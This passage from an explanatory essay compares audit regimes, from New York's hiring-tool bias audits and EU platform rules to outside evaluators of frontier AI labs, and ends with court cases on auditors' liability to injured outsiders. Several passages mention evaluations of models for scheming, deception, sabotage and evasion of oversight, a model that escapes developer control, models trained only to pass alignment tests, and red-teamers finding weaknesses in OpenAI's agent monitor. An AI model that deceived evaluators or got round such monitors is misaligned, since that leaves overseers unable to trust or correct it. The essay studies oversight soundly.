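s ÷ (n + x) and (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

In the earlier example, the software advanced 45 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.9. Suppose another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women the software rejected, the women's selection rate would be 45 ÷ 150, or 30%, and their impact ratio would be 0.6. If the software had instead advanced all 50 of those women, their rate would be 63%, higher than the men's.

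By this method, the true ratio could have been below 0.8 for 70% of the reported ratios. This is a worst case, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

Some companies made much stronger claims about their audits than the data could support. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where it lacked demographic data for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone.

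### How the auditors worked

*Auditing Work* draws on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts, conducted between July and December 2023. Most liked the law's aims but didn't think it worked well. Getting data was a common problem, because the employer buys the audit while the vendor often holds the records. Some vendors refused to share them or pointed to confidentiality agreements. One client had no data on applicants' sex and assumed that half were women because about half the US population is.

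One auditor said the rules barely specify how to choose the records, so an auditor acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The same auditor said they would never do this. But auditors' good character was a weak safeguard in Gujarat, and nobody rechecks the New York audits.

The city also left auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. The rules don't specify whether an audit covers the software alone or the whole hiring process. An auditor who examines only the software could miss a manager who ignores its recommendations for one group of applicants.

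Auditors compete on price as well. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), the audit firm Eticas.ai describes software that checks compliance with Local Law 144 "at a fraction of the cost of manual auditing". Cheaper audits could be good for everyone, because the required arithmetic is simple and employers would have less reason to avoid being audited. The saving becomes a problem if nobody checks where the client's data came from.

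One interviewee said their firm cared about candidates but didn't think it had to satisfy a candidate's needs while satisfying the company's. That is a reasonable account of a contract in which the company is the client, so lawmakers who don't change that arrangement can't count on the auditor to look after candidates.

The law had some benefits inside companies. One auditor said it had got clients to think about responsible AI and document how their systems worked. Another thought such documents showed staff that they were entitled to a say in how the company used AI. These changes might eventually help applicants, but nobody has measured that.

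### Enforcement before and after the comptroller's review

The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on the law's first two years and called this system ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible. The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems.

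This was in effect a check on the regulator's work. It also suggests that the small number of complaints is poor evidence that employers were obeying the law. An applicant who never learns that software rejected them does not know to complain, and one who called would probably have got no help. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in 2025.

The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff and ask for demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became its commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November warning to clients, reports that the mayor has expanded the department's budget and staff, and advises companies to list the hiring tools they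 use. Law firms gain from telling clients to worry, but the department does have more money and staff, which could raise violators' chance of getting caught from almost nothing.

Other states have not copied New York's audit requirement. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes a Connecticut law that draws on New York's but requires employers to notify applicants instead of auditing the tool. It takes effect in October 2027. Connecticut courts may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when someone sues, which gives employers a reason to test without requiring them to. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited the use of AI in employment decisions if the effect is discriminatory, whether or not anyone has audited the tool.

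### What a rejected applicant can do with the audit

Suppose a woman is rejected for a job in New York and looks up the employer's audit. It lists an impact ratio of 0.74 for women, which means the tool advanced women at 74% of the rate for men. The auditor may have combined data from several companies to get that figure. She still doesn't know her own score, what the tool measured or whether it judged her correctly.

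She can report the employer to the city if it had no audit or gave no notice, according to NYC DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. She can't sue under Local Law 144. She could use the 0.74 in a case under ordinary discrimination law. It would help justify a closer look at the employer, but she would still need a lawyer and much more evidence.

In theory the law helps a job applicant before she applies, because a notice tells her about the hiring tool and she can ask for another kind of assessment. But the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law requires it, for example because of a disability. Otherwise she can only apply elsewhere, and most employers publish no audit she could use to compare them. None of the reports in *Null Compliance* explained enough to guide that choice, and the study's trained students often ran out of time before finding anything.

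The best defence of the law is that other people can use the reports on job applicants' behalf. Before it took effect, outsiders mostly saw the audits that companies such as HireVue and pymetrics chose to advertise. Gerchick and colleagues could expose the random scores, missing data and exaggerated claims only because employers had to publish their audits. Journalists, lawyers and other researchers can now search all the results in a public dataset that Gerchick and colleagues compiled. One auditor compared the law to a first pancake, which always comes out badly but makes the later ones better.

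That defence would be stronger if employers couldn't choose what to publish and for how long. The city keeps no central collection, and Gerchick and colleagues saw companies replace old audits with new ones at the same web address. The researchers spent hundreds of hours finding and copying reports. They recommend that companies send every audit to the regulator, in a standard format, for permanent publication. This would be cheap and would make it harder for an employer to withdraw an embarrassing result.

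### Yearly audits of large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act imposes a much broader audit on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires each to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the platform meets its duties under the act, which include explaining to users why it removed their posts, offering a feed that doesn't depend on profiling them, and assessing risks to children and to people's mental health.

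The platform selects the auditor, within limits. The fee can't depend on the result, the same firm can't do these audits for more than ten years in a row, and the auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the audit in the previous 12 months. But a strict auditor can still lose next year's audit, as under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. If the opinion isn't fully positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the platform has a month to adopt them or explain why it won't. The platform must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, together with its risk assessment and its response to the auditor. It may remove confidential information from the public version.

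The first reports appeared in late 2024. Several gave negative opinions, so auditors chosen and paid by a platform will sometimes record its failures in public. But some auditors declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating, which left some of the questions that mattered most to users unanswered.

Researchers have criticised both the standards and the choice of auditors. The act tells platforms to reduce "systemic risks" without saying how much reduction is enough, so an auditor may judge a platform against a benchmark that the platform proposed. The legal scholars Petros Terzis, Michael Veale and Noëlle Gaumann warned in 2024 that traditional audit firms, with their standard methods and tight timetables, could make the act less effective than intended.

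Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine audit regimes, including this one, in *Public vs Private Bodies*. They found that public bodies tend to be more involved where mistakes could seriously hurt outsiders and where checking a company's claims is expensive. For advanced AI, they suggest appointing audit firms from a pool according to their expertise. Their comparison shows what governments usually do, but they did not measure how well any of the nine regimes worked.

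A teenager whose feed keeps showing videos about extreme dieting can read the platform's audit, but it won't explain why the feed recommends them. Other parts of the act let users complain to a national regulator and seek compensation for losses caused by a breach. An auditor's negative opinion on the protection of children might support a complaint or a claim.

The Commission can also act without the audits. In December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million, partly because its blue ticks misled users about which accounts were verified. It had opened the investigation in December 2023, almost a year before the first audit reports came out.

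### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act relies less on outside examiners. Before a company can sell a "high-risk" AI system, the Act requires a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the legal requirements. Hiring software is high-risk, but its provider does the assessment itself. Some biometric systems and AI in products such as medical devices need assessment by an outside organisation called a notified body, which the provider chooses and pays. The wellbeing chatbot would probably need neither kind of assessment unless it counted as a medical device.

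These duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026. In 2026, the EU agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for hiring software and other stand-alone systems, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

A rejected applicant won't receive the provider's assessment, most of which goes into technical files for the authorities. But the act gives people a right to ask the employer to explain the role of a high-risk system in a decision that significantly affects them. A New York bias audit would not include that information about an applicant's own case.

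## Audits of frontier AI developers: access, payment and publication

Neither the vendor of the wellbeing chatbot nor the employer can examine how the frontier lab trained the underlying model. A few outside organisations can, because labs have given them access, and they work mostly under private contracts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the public rarely sees the terms of these contracts, and that the developer can strongly influence what outsiders assess, when they assess it and what they publish.

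Much of this work is evaluation or review rather than audit, because there are no agreed criteria for a lab to pass or fail. States have started to write audits of frontier developers into law, but the first compulsory ones won't begin until 2028.

### What an evaluator needs from a lab

Anyone can study flattery by sending a public chatbot 3,000 messages and counting the bad answers, but this shows little about an unreleased model or about how the lab would notice misbehavior. Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models for several labs, told CNBC that judging a whole system may require access to the model's instructions, tools and permissions, the security controls around it, and logs of what it tried to do. 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”* (2026), a Chinese account of CNBC's report, also includes Ziegler's warning that a serious risk might still appear only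 in a combination of conditions that the evaluator never triggers.

The nonprofit METR has done more of this work than most. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating labs let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. In an earlier review of Anthropic, METR used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. The documents are useful partly because staff wrote them for another purpose. Answers and interviews can fill gaps, but they depend on busy employees making time and being candid.

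This kind of access can reveal that a public statement is accurate but incomplete. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the report. The central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible, and one indicator implied 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", a criticism it could make only because it had read both versions.

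### Influence without a fee

Donors fund METR, and labs supply it with access and tokens, the units of model use they normally sell. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It therefore doesn't need lab fees to pay its staff, which removes the most obvious reason to please a lab.

But a lab can also withdraw access, and an evaluator without access can't do the work its donors want. In the earlier inequality for a false pass, d × V > q × P, V can stand for the value of access next year. In a hypothetical example, donors give an evaluator $5 million a year for work inside one lab, and a harsh report raises the chance that the lab ends the arrangement from 10% to 40%. The report then costs the evaluator an expected $1.5 million in lost work, although the lab has never paid it.

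Losing one of 200 clients would also hurt an accountancy firm less than losing one of five frontier labs would hurt an evaluator. But donors may give more to an evaluator that has shown it will criticise a lab, and $71 million makes it easier to refuse bad terms. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR acknowledges its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

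Jobs create a similar pressure, because labs and evaluators recruit from the same small group of specialists. During METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic, one team member discussed a job with the company, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. This was sensible, but it depended on the employee telling METR about the discussions.

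A lab can also influence a finding by choosing who evaluates its model. Three honest and competent evaluators might read the same evidence and judge a model's risk low, moderate or high, because they disagree about how much proof of safety a lab should have to provide. If the lab invites the one that has usually judged risks to be low, the public gets a reassuring report even though nobody has distorted the findings. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) found experts worried about independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators.

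### METR's staff inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier labs, citing the supervisors who work inside banks. He said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Within days, OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence". Two people told Reuters that both companies were privately seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets.

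Anthropic's arrangement with METR gives evaluators more freedom than earlier arrangements did. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace and could use internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their reports, as Boero emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions.

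Between August 12 and October 29, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times as fast.

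Readers can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold secrets that might help its competitors move faster. METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, and said the public would have to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal.

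For the assessment, METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped that check about halfway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. There may have been a good reason, but a lab that can cancel a check can keep the result out of the report without redacting anything.

METR still disagreed with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but described it as plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is good evidence that an unpaid evaluator can contradict a lab it depends on for access. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if an evaluator concluded that the lab should withdraw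 its main product, since that finding would hurt the lab far more.

### Redaction, delay and veto

The right to publish without a veto doesn't determine how much the public learns, as four recent arrangements show.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators could examine | What the lab could do to the report |
|---|---|---|
| METR's risk report on several labs, early 2026 | Internal models, their raw reasoning and other non-public information | Decide which non-public information METR could disclose |
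| METR's review of Anthropic's report on misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto the review or redact any part of it |
| METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data and staff, with employee-like access | Redact non-public information |
| OpenAI's four embedded assessors, announced November 2026 | Whatever falls within each assessor's agreed scope | Redact confidential information and ask for delays |

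Anthropic had the most control over the misalignment review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that the company made no redactions and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during its review. The assessment that Anthropic couldn't veto did contain redactions, probably because its evaluators saw more confidential information and included more of it in their report. Deeper access should make METR's conclusions more reliable, but it also left more of the supporting evidence hidden from everyone else.

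Redactions can mislead readers even if the lab has an honest reason for each one. Suppose an evaluator collects ten pieces of evidence, five reassuring and five alarming. Four of the alarming ones concern training methods that a competitor could copy, so the lab removes them. The published report contains five reassuring facts and one alarming one. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information relevant to a model's risk often overlaps with what labs consider crucial intellectual property, and that this leads to arguments and redactions.

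When Anthropic redacts a report, METR's best protection is its right to disclose the redaction and say whether a conclusion depended on the missing material. Readers would then at least know if the published facts didn't fully explain the evaluator's concern. A job applicant in New York gets no equivalent warning when an employer decides not to publish an audit. Delays matter too, because a warning published three months late may concern a model that users have already replaced.

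### Who pays the other evaluators

Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Its arrangement with the consultancy Accenture fits that principle poorly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluators directly and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

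Anthropic conceded in the same announcement that pooled or government money would be better, and said it was paying because neither existed yet. That is a fair reason for a first step. A billion dollars over five years averages $200 million a year, about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion, so the firm could survive losing the work. The partners who run it might worry more about losing it, and Accenture's other staff would still need Anthropic's tools. Accenture and Anthropic's other evaluators get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish.

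OpenAI's four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that the four would publish independently, subject to redactions and requests for delay. METR and Transluce are nonprofits, and METR relies on donors. Goodfire is a venture-backed company whose investors include OpenAI's rival Anthropic. A harsh report on OpenAI could help Anthropic, so readers should know about the investment, even if Goodfire's researchers are scrupulous. This conflict is unusual because it would tend to make the assessor too strict.

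The labs have also discussed barring an embedded evaluator from working at another lab at the same time, according to Reuters. This would make leaks less likely, but it would also leave the evaluator's staff more dependent on one lab and less able to compare that lab's practices with a competitor's.

These evaluators can only investigate and report. Bank supervisors can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth, force out managers or, in an extreme case, close it, Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law expert and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, told CNBC. Hill thought evaluators would resemble an internal compliance department if a lab picked them, controlled what they saw and could ignore their conclusions.

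Ziegler agreed that evaluators have no veto, but said they can put a missed risk on record and force the lab to make an informed decision before release. METR's work has had some effect of this kind. One of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its live systems, though METR hadn't verified the fixes. Hill acknowledged that bank supervision has its own failures. Supervisors with all those powers have missed major collapses, and after a crisis critics often accuse them of growing too close to the banks.

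### The proposal for AI Assurance Levels

The most detailed plan for making such arrangements dependable is a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues. Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes frontier auditing. The plan has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

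- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about a particular system. The paper recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI in general.
- AAL-2 gives auditors more non-public information, relies less on the company's word and looks at risks across the whole company. The paper proposes it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
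- AAL-3 would leave auditors with fewer assumptions to take on trust, but the technology and organisations for it don't exist yet.
- AAL-4, also not yet feasible, would let auditors rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter.

This scale would help employers choose a chatbot. They now see the same phrase, "independently evaluated", on products from a lab that allowed two weeks of testing and a lab that admitted six people for months. METR's access at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1. But Brundage and colleagues say auditors should be able to examine compute allocation, among other things, and Anthropic dropped the check on it.

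An audit can provide a high level of assurance about a narrow question. An auditor could be nearly certain that a lab protects its model from thieves and have no opinion on whether the model flatters people. To address this, the paper also defines a broad set of risks, including misuse by criminals, unintended behaviour that harms users, theft of a model or user data, and social effects such as addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm. It gives false medical information as an example of a failure that developers need to prevent. Under this plan, a frontier audit would cover the case of the employee with the tight chest.

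The paper's conflict-of-interest rules address most of the pressures described above. Auditors would have to disclose financial relationships. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and people moving between labs and auditors would face a cooling-off period. Auditors could set their own criteria, while the company could correct factual errors. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees American accountants, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

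The plan is less definite about payment. It calls for urgent work on alternatives that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, so for now those companies might still pay. An oversight board wouldn't remove an auditor's wish to be rehired, just as it didn't in accounting after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

Several of the paper's contributors have something to gain from it. Some work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would have more work if labs had to undergo audits. Two work for AIUC, which sells AI certificates and insurance. AIUC also funds AVERI, as do philanthropic donors such as Coefficient Giving. The paper recommends that governments require frontier companies to carry explicit insurance cover for AI risks when they bid for public contracts, which may be good policy but would also benefit an AI insurer. The paper states that contributors don't necessarily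 endorse every claim in it.

Disclosure is the easiest of these reforms to adopt without a new law. METR contributed to AEF-1, a disclosure standard for outside evaluations. Readers of METR's November reports learn about the free tokens, the job offer, the cancelled check and the redactions, and can decide how far to trust the results. But disclosure doesn't supply the missing evidence, and few employees deciding whether to confide in a chatbot will study an evaluator's conflict-of-interest statement.

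The plan would also give users the least information about the results. Boards, executives and sometimes regulators would receive the full report, while outsiders could get a summary or a redacted version. It is reasonable to withhold details that would help an attacker. But users will have nothing else to read, so the summary has to be clear about whether the auditors looked at medical advice and what they found.

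### State laws and the bills in Congress

At the federal level, American labs have so far made promises. Anthropic and others pledged in a White House accord to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Under such an accord, the lab chooses and pays the auditor.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster described as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028. Because they are compulsory and annual, a developer can't invite evaluators only in a good year. The requirement doesn't by itself remove the auditor's incentive to please the developer, because a company that must obtain an audit normally finds and pays the auditor, as in New York City and the EU.

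Audits under California's SB 813 are voluntary. A developer that wants one may pay its auditor a market-rate fee, but the fee can't depend on the result. A lab couldn't, for example, agree to pay $2 million for a pass and nothing for a fail. It can still replace a strict auditor the following year, as large platforms can under the EU's rules.

The market-rate rule should prevent a lab from hiding a bribe in an inflated fee, but it wouldn't stop the market rate from falling below the cost of proper work, as happened in Gujarat.

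Making audits voluntary may be reasonable. Stahl and Strausz's economic model suggests that when good sellers buy certificates, buyers become suspicious of sellers that don't. Frontier labs are few enough that journalists and large customers would notice which one had refused an audit. But an employee who uses an AI model through a vendor's wellbeing app may not know which lab made it.

AB 1405, another California measure, provides for a state registry of AI auditors by 2029. Clients could look up auditors in the registry, and auditors would have more reason to be careful because they could lose their registration. But the audit report goes to the auditee. A registered auditor could therefore tell a lab or vendor that its chatbot mishandles emergencies, while the people using the chatbot learn only that the auditor is registered.

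AB 1405 also restricts auditors' employment with the companies they audit, though an early draft was stricter. Such bans matter because an auditor may be agreeable in the hope of a future job. For a specialist who could double their pay by joining a lab, that job may be worth more than repeat audits are to their current employer. But a very strict ban could leave auditing to people who know less, because few people understand how frontier models work, and most of them have worked at labs or might want to. METR's case shows a lighter alternative, in which the evaluator discloses the employment talks and a colleague rechecks the work, but this wouldn't remove the temptation.

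Congress could override some of these state requirements, and if it did so before 2028, the Illinois audits might never start. Anthropic shared a draft federal bill that leaked in the autumn of 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal law on frontier AI, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. The draft would have replaced so much state law that Mowshowitz wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better but defended its wider record, including its support for state safety laws when that was politically risky.

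Lawmakers have mostly aimed such measures at catastrophes. California's SB 53, which Amodei says Anthropic helped to pass, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks but doesn't require audits. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It also covers only certain kinds of incident, such as help with biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. If a model talked 200 people out of seeing a doctor in 200 separate conversations, no single incident would come close to that threshold.

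### Whether audits of catastrophic risk serve users

Supporters of these audits can reasonably reply that users are members of the public, and that a pandemic or a collapse of the power grid would hurt them more than a flattering chatbot would. Suppose a lab's model has 100 million users and a one in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to a disaster that kills a million people, which works out to 100 expected deaths a year. An audit that cut the risk by a quarter would save an average of 25 lives a year, including some users' lives. No customer would pay for that protection alone, so governments have a good reason to require it.

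Suppose the same model also gives fatally bad medical advice to one user in 500,000 each year, causing 200 deaths. The audit of catastrophic risk prevents none of them because it didn't check medical advice. These numbers are made up, and with others the disaster would account for most of the harm. The two kinds of audit reduce different harms, so doing one well doesn't justify skipping the other.

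Outside evaluators have mostly covered subjects remote from everyday use. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged external tests of long-running autonomous work, scheming, deception, evasion of oversight, laboratory planning and cyberattacks. In July 2026, Apollo Research examined GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. METR found that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but the employee cannot tell from that finding whether those models recognise a heart problem.

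Audits that serve the developer can also benefit users. A model that would deceive its developer may also deceive a user, and better security at a lab protects the conversations it stores. Evaluators inside a lab can learn whether managers listen to staff who raise concerns, which affects every kind of harm. These benefits are unplanned, like those a vendor's security audit brings to its customers, and they are hard to count. An evaluator studying sabotage also has no reason to report how often a model encourages someone to stay up talking.

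Audits of catastrophic risk are also difficult because nobody yet knows how to do them well. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment test may only show that the lab's training taught the model to pass it. Cotra proposes that labs publish more of the evidence so that others can argue about it and methods can improve, but the redactions at Anthropic work against that. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, commented on METR's new access that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well.

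Everyday conduct is easier to study because an examiner can hold 300 conversations about chest pain with a model, ask doctors to judge the replies and have someone else repeat the test, without seeing any trade secrets. An evaluator inside a lab could also use real conversation logs, with privacy protections, to find out how often such conversations happen and how they end. METR's six people at Anthropic and OpenAI's four assessors already work close to that information, but nobody has announced that their job includes measuring it.

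## Whether an injured user can hold the auditor liable

Suppose an audit firm tests how a wellbeing chatbot handles chest pain, but a careless examiner accepts "try a breathing exercise" as good advice, and the firm passes the product. An employee with chest pain then follows that advice and has a heart attack. The vendor can probably sue the firm for bad work because it paid for the audit, but it is much less certain that the employee can sue.

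Liability to users affects what auditors look for. Suppose a proper test of medical emergencies would cost the auditor $20,000 and prevent $400,000 of harm to users. An auditor that owes users nothing saves $20,000 by skipping the test. If injured users could sue and recovered 10% of their losses on average, skipping it would cost the auditor an expected $40,000. If they recovered only 3%, the expected cost would be $12,000, and the auditor would still save money by skipping the test. Liability therefore changes an auditor's behaviour only if enough injured people learn about the audit and can prove that it was careless.

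To win a negligence claim, the employee would have to show that the auditor owed them a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm someone), that the auditor breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. A claim under the audit contract would face the rule of privity, which allows only the parties to a contract to sue on it. The main exception is for a third-party beneficiary, an outsider whom the parties intended the contract to benefit. A contract that promised a careful examination to the vendor "and its users" might give the employee such a claim, but auditors often state in their contracts that no outsider is meant to benefit.

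### An accountant's duty to a lender

The classic American case on auditors' liability to outsiders is *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (Cardozo, 1931), from New York's highest court. In 1924 the accountancy firm Touche, Niven certified the balance sheet of a rubber importer, Fred Stern, and supplied 32 signed copies for the company to show to banks and others. The balance sheet showed a net worth of about $1.07 million, but the company was insolvent, and an employee had added $706,843 of invented sales to its ledger. The auditors said they had sampled about 200 invoices but didn't claim to have looked at the 17 suspicious ones behind those sales. Ultramares, a finance company, relied on the certificate to make loans to Stern, which then went bankrupt. A jury awarded Ultramares $187,576.

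Cardozo agreed that a jury could find the audit careless but ruled that the accountants owed Ultramares no duty to be careful. Otherwise, one blunder could expose them to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He contrasted this with an earlier case in which a seller of beans had asked public weighers to certify a shipment's weight for the buyer. The weighers were liable to the buyer for a mistake because the whole purpose of their job was to inform that buyer. The audit was mainly for Stern's benefit, and the accountants didn't know who would read it.

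Many American courts have since relaxed this rule for a limited group of people who the auditor knows will rely on the report. An employer that the vendor named before the audit might qualify, but thousands of unnamed employees probably wouldn't.

*Ultramares* does not shield auditors from fraud claims, and fraud includes pretending to know something they don't. Cardozo ordered a new trial on the fraud claim because the accountants had certified that the balance sheet matched the books, and a jury might conclude that they had never checked. An auditor that signed results from AI safety tests nobody had run could be liable to outsiders on the same basis.

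Ultramares had also lost only money. Cardozo acknowledged that a manufacturer could already owe a duty to strangers whom its careless work might physically injure, and later claimants have relied heavily on this difference between financial loss and physical injury.

### A magazine's seal on a pair of shoes

In March 1966 a Californian named Hanberry bought a pair of shoes, slipped on her vinyl kitchen floor the same day and was badly hurt. The shoes carried the seal of *Good Housekeeping*, which told readers it had satisfied itself that the products it advertised were "good ones". Hanberry said she bought the shoes because of the seal. She alleged that Hearst, the magazine's publisher, took money for the seal and either never tested the shoes or tested them carelessly.

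In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (Ault, 1969), a California appeal court let an injured buyer sue Hearst over a product that carried its seal of approval. Hearst had no contract with her, but the court held that it had a duty to take ordinary care when it issued the seal, because it had endorsed the product for profit to persuade people to buy it. Hearst argued that calling products "good ones" was only an opinion. The court replied that Hearst could be liable for careless opinions as well as careless statements of fact, because it had presented itself as a disinterested outsider with special knowledge.

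The court refused to hold Hearst liable for every defective pair of shoes, as a manufacturer might be. At most, Hearst had implied that it tested samples. The same limit would suit AI audits, since no auditor can read every conversation a chatbot will have. The court decided only that Hanberry could bring her claim, not whether Hearst had been careless or the shoes were dangerous.

An employee who signed up for the chatbot because of a paid safety badge could make a similar argument. The argument would be weaker for an employee who hadn't noticed the badge, or if the badge covered only data security. *Hanberry* is also unusual. *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (California Court of Appeal, 1987) described it as the only reported California decision to have held a publisher liable for a product advertised in its magazine.

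The *Hanberry* rule requires a physical injury. The law firm Severson & Werson summarises a later case in which a shopper complained that a poultry producer's chickens carried a false certificate of humane treatment. The shopper had suffered no physical injury, so the rule did not apply. A heart attack would meet the requirement, but a leaked conversation or a friendship lost after months of flattery probably wouldn't.

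### A "superior" rating before a listeria outbreak

On July 25, 2011, a food-safety auditor gave the packing house of Jensen Farms, a Colorado melon grower, a "superior" rating and a score of 96%. About a week later, health officials identified the first victim of a listeria outbreak that they eventually traced to the farm's cantaloupes. The outbreak killed 33 people. Federal inspectors then heavily criticised conditions that the auditor had marked as in "total compliance". The auditor worked for a subcontractor of Primus, which the farm or its distributor had hired.

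Victims and their families sued Primus in several states. One of them was the daughter of Donald Dechow, who died after eating the melon. Primus cited *Ultramares* and argued that it owed nothing to a person with whom it had no contract. A federal judge rejected this in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana's *Dechow v. Frontera Produce LTD et al* (2014) and applied a rule from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. The rule concerns someone who provides a service that they should recognise as necessary to protect other people. If they do it carelessly and somebody suffers physical harm, they can be liable in any of these situations:

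- Their carelessness increased the risk.
- They had taken over a duty that their client owed to the injured person.
- The harm occurred because the client or the injured person relied on the service.

The judge let the case continue because the daughter alleged that Primus had agreed to check that the melons would be safe for consumers, and that the distributor had advertised them as "Primus Certified". At that stage, the judge had to assume her allegations were true.

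Courts disagreed about whether Primus, a food-safety auditor, owed a duty to consumers. The FDA Law Blog's *FSMA and Auditor Liability* describes an early ruling that it did not, because Primus had given its report only to the farm, nobody had shown that the victim relied on it, and no law required the audit. All three points could apply to a private audit of a chatbot. In Colorado, a judge who had dismissed a claim against Primus reconsidered and allowed it, Natural Products Insider reported. In *Three Years Since People Died from Cantaloupe*, Marler counted nine courts in favour of a duty and three against. Marler represented victims, so this is one side's count.

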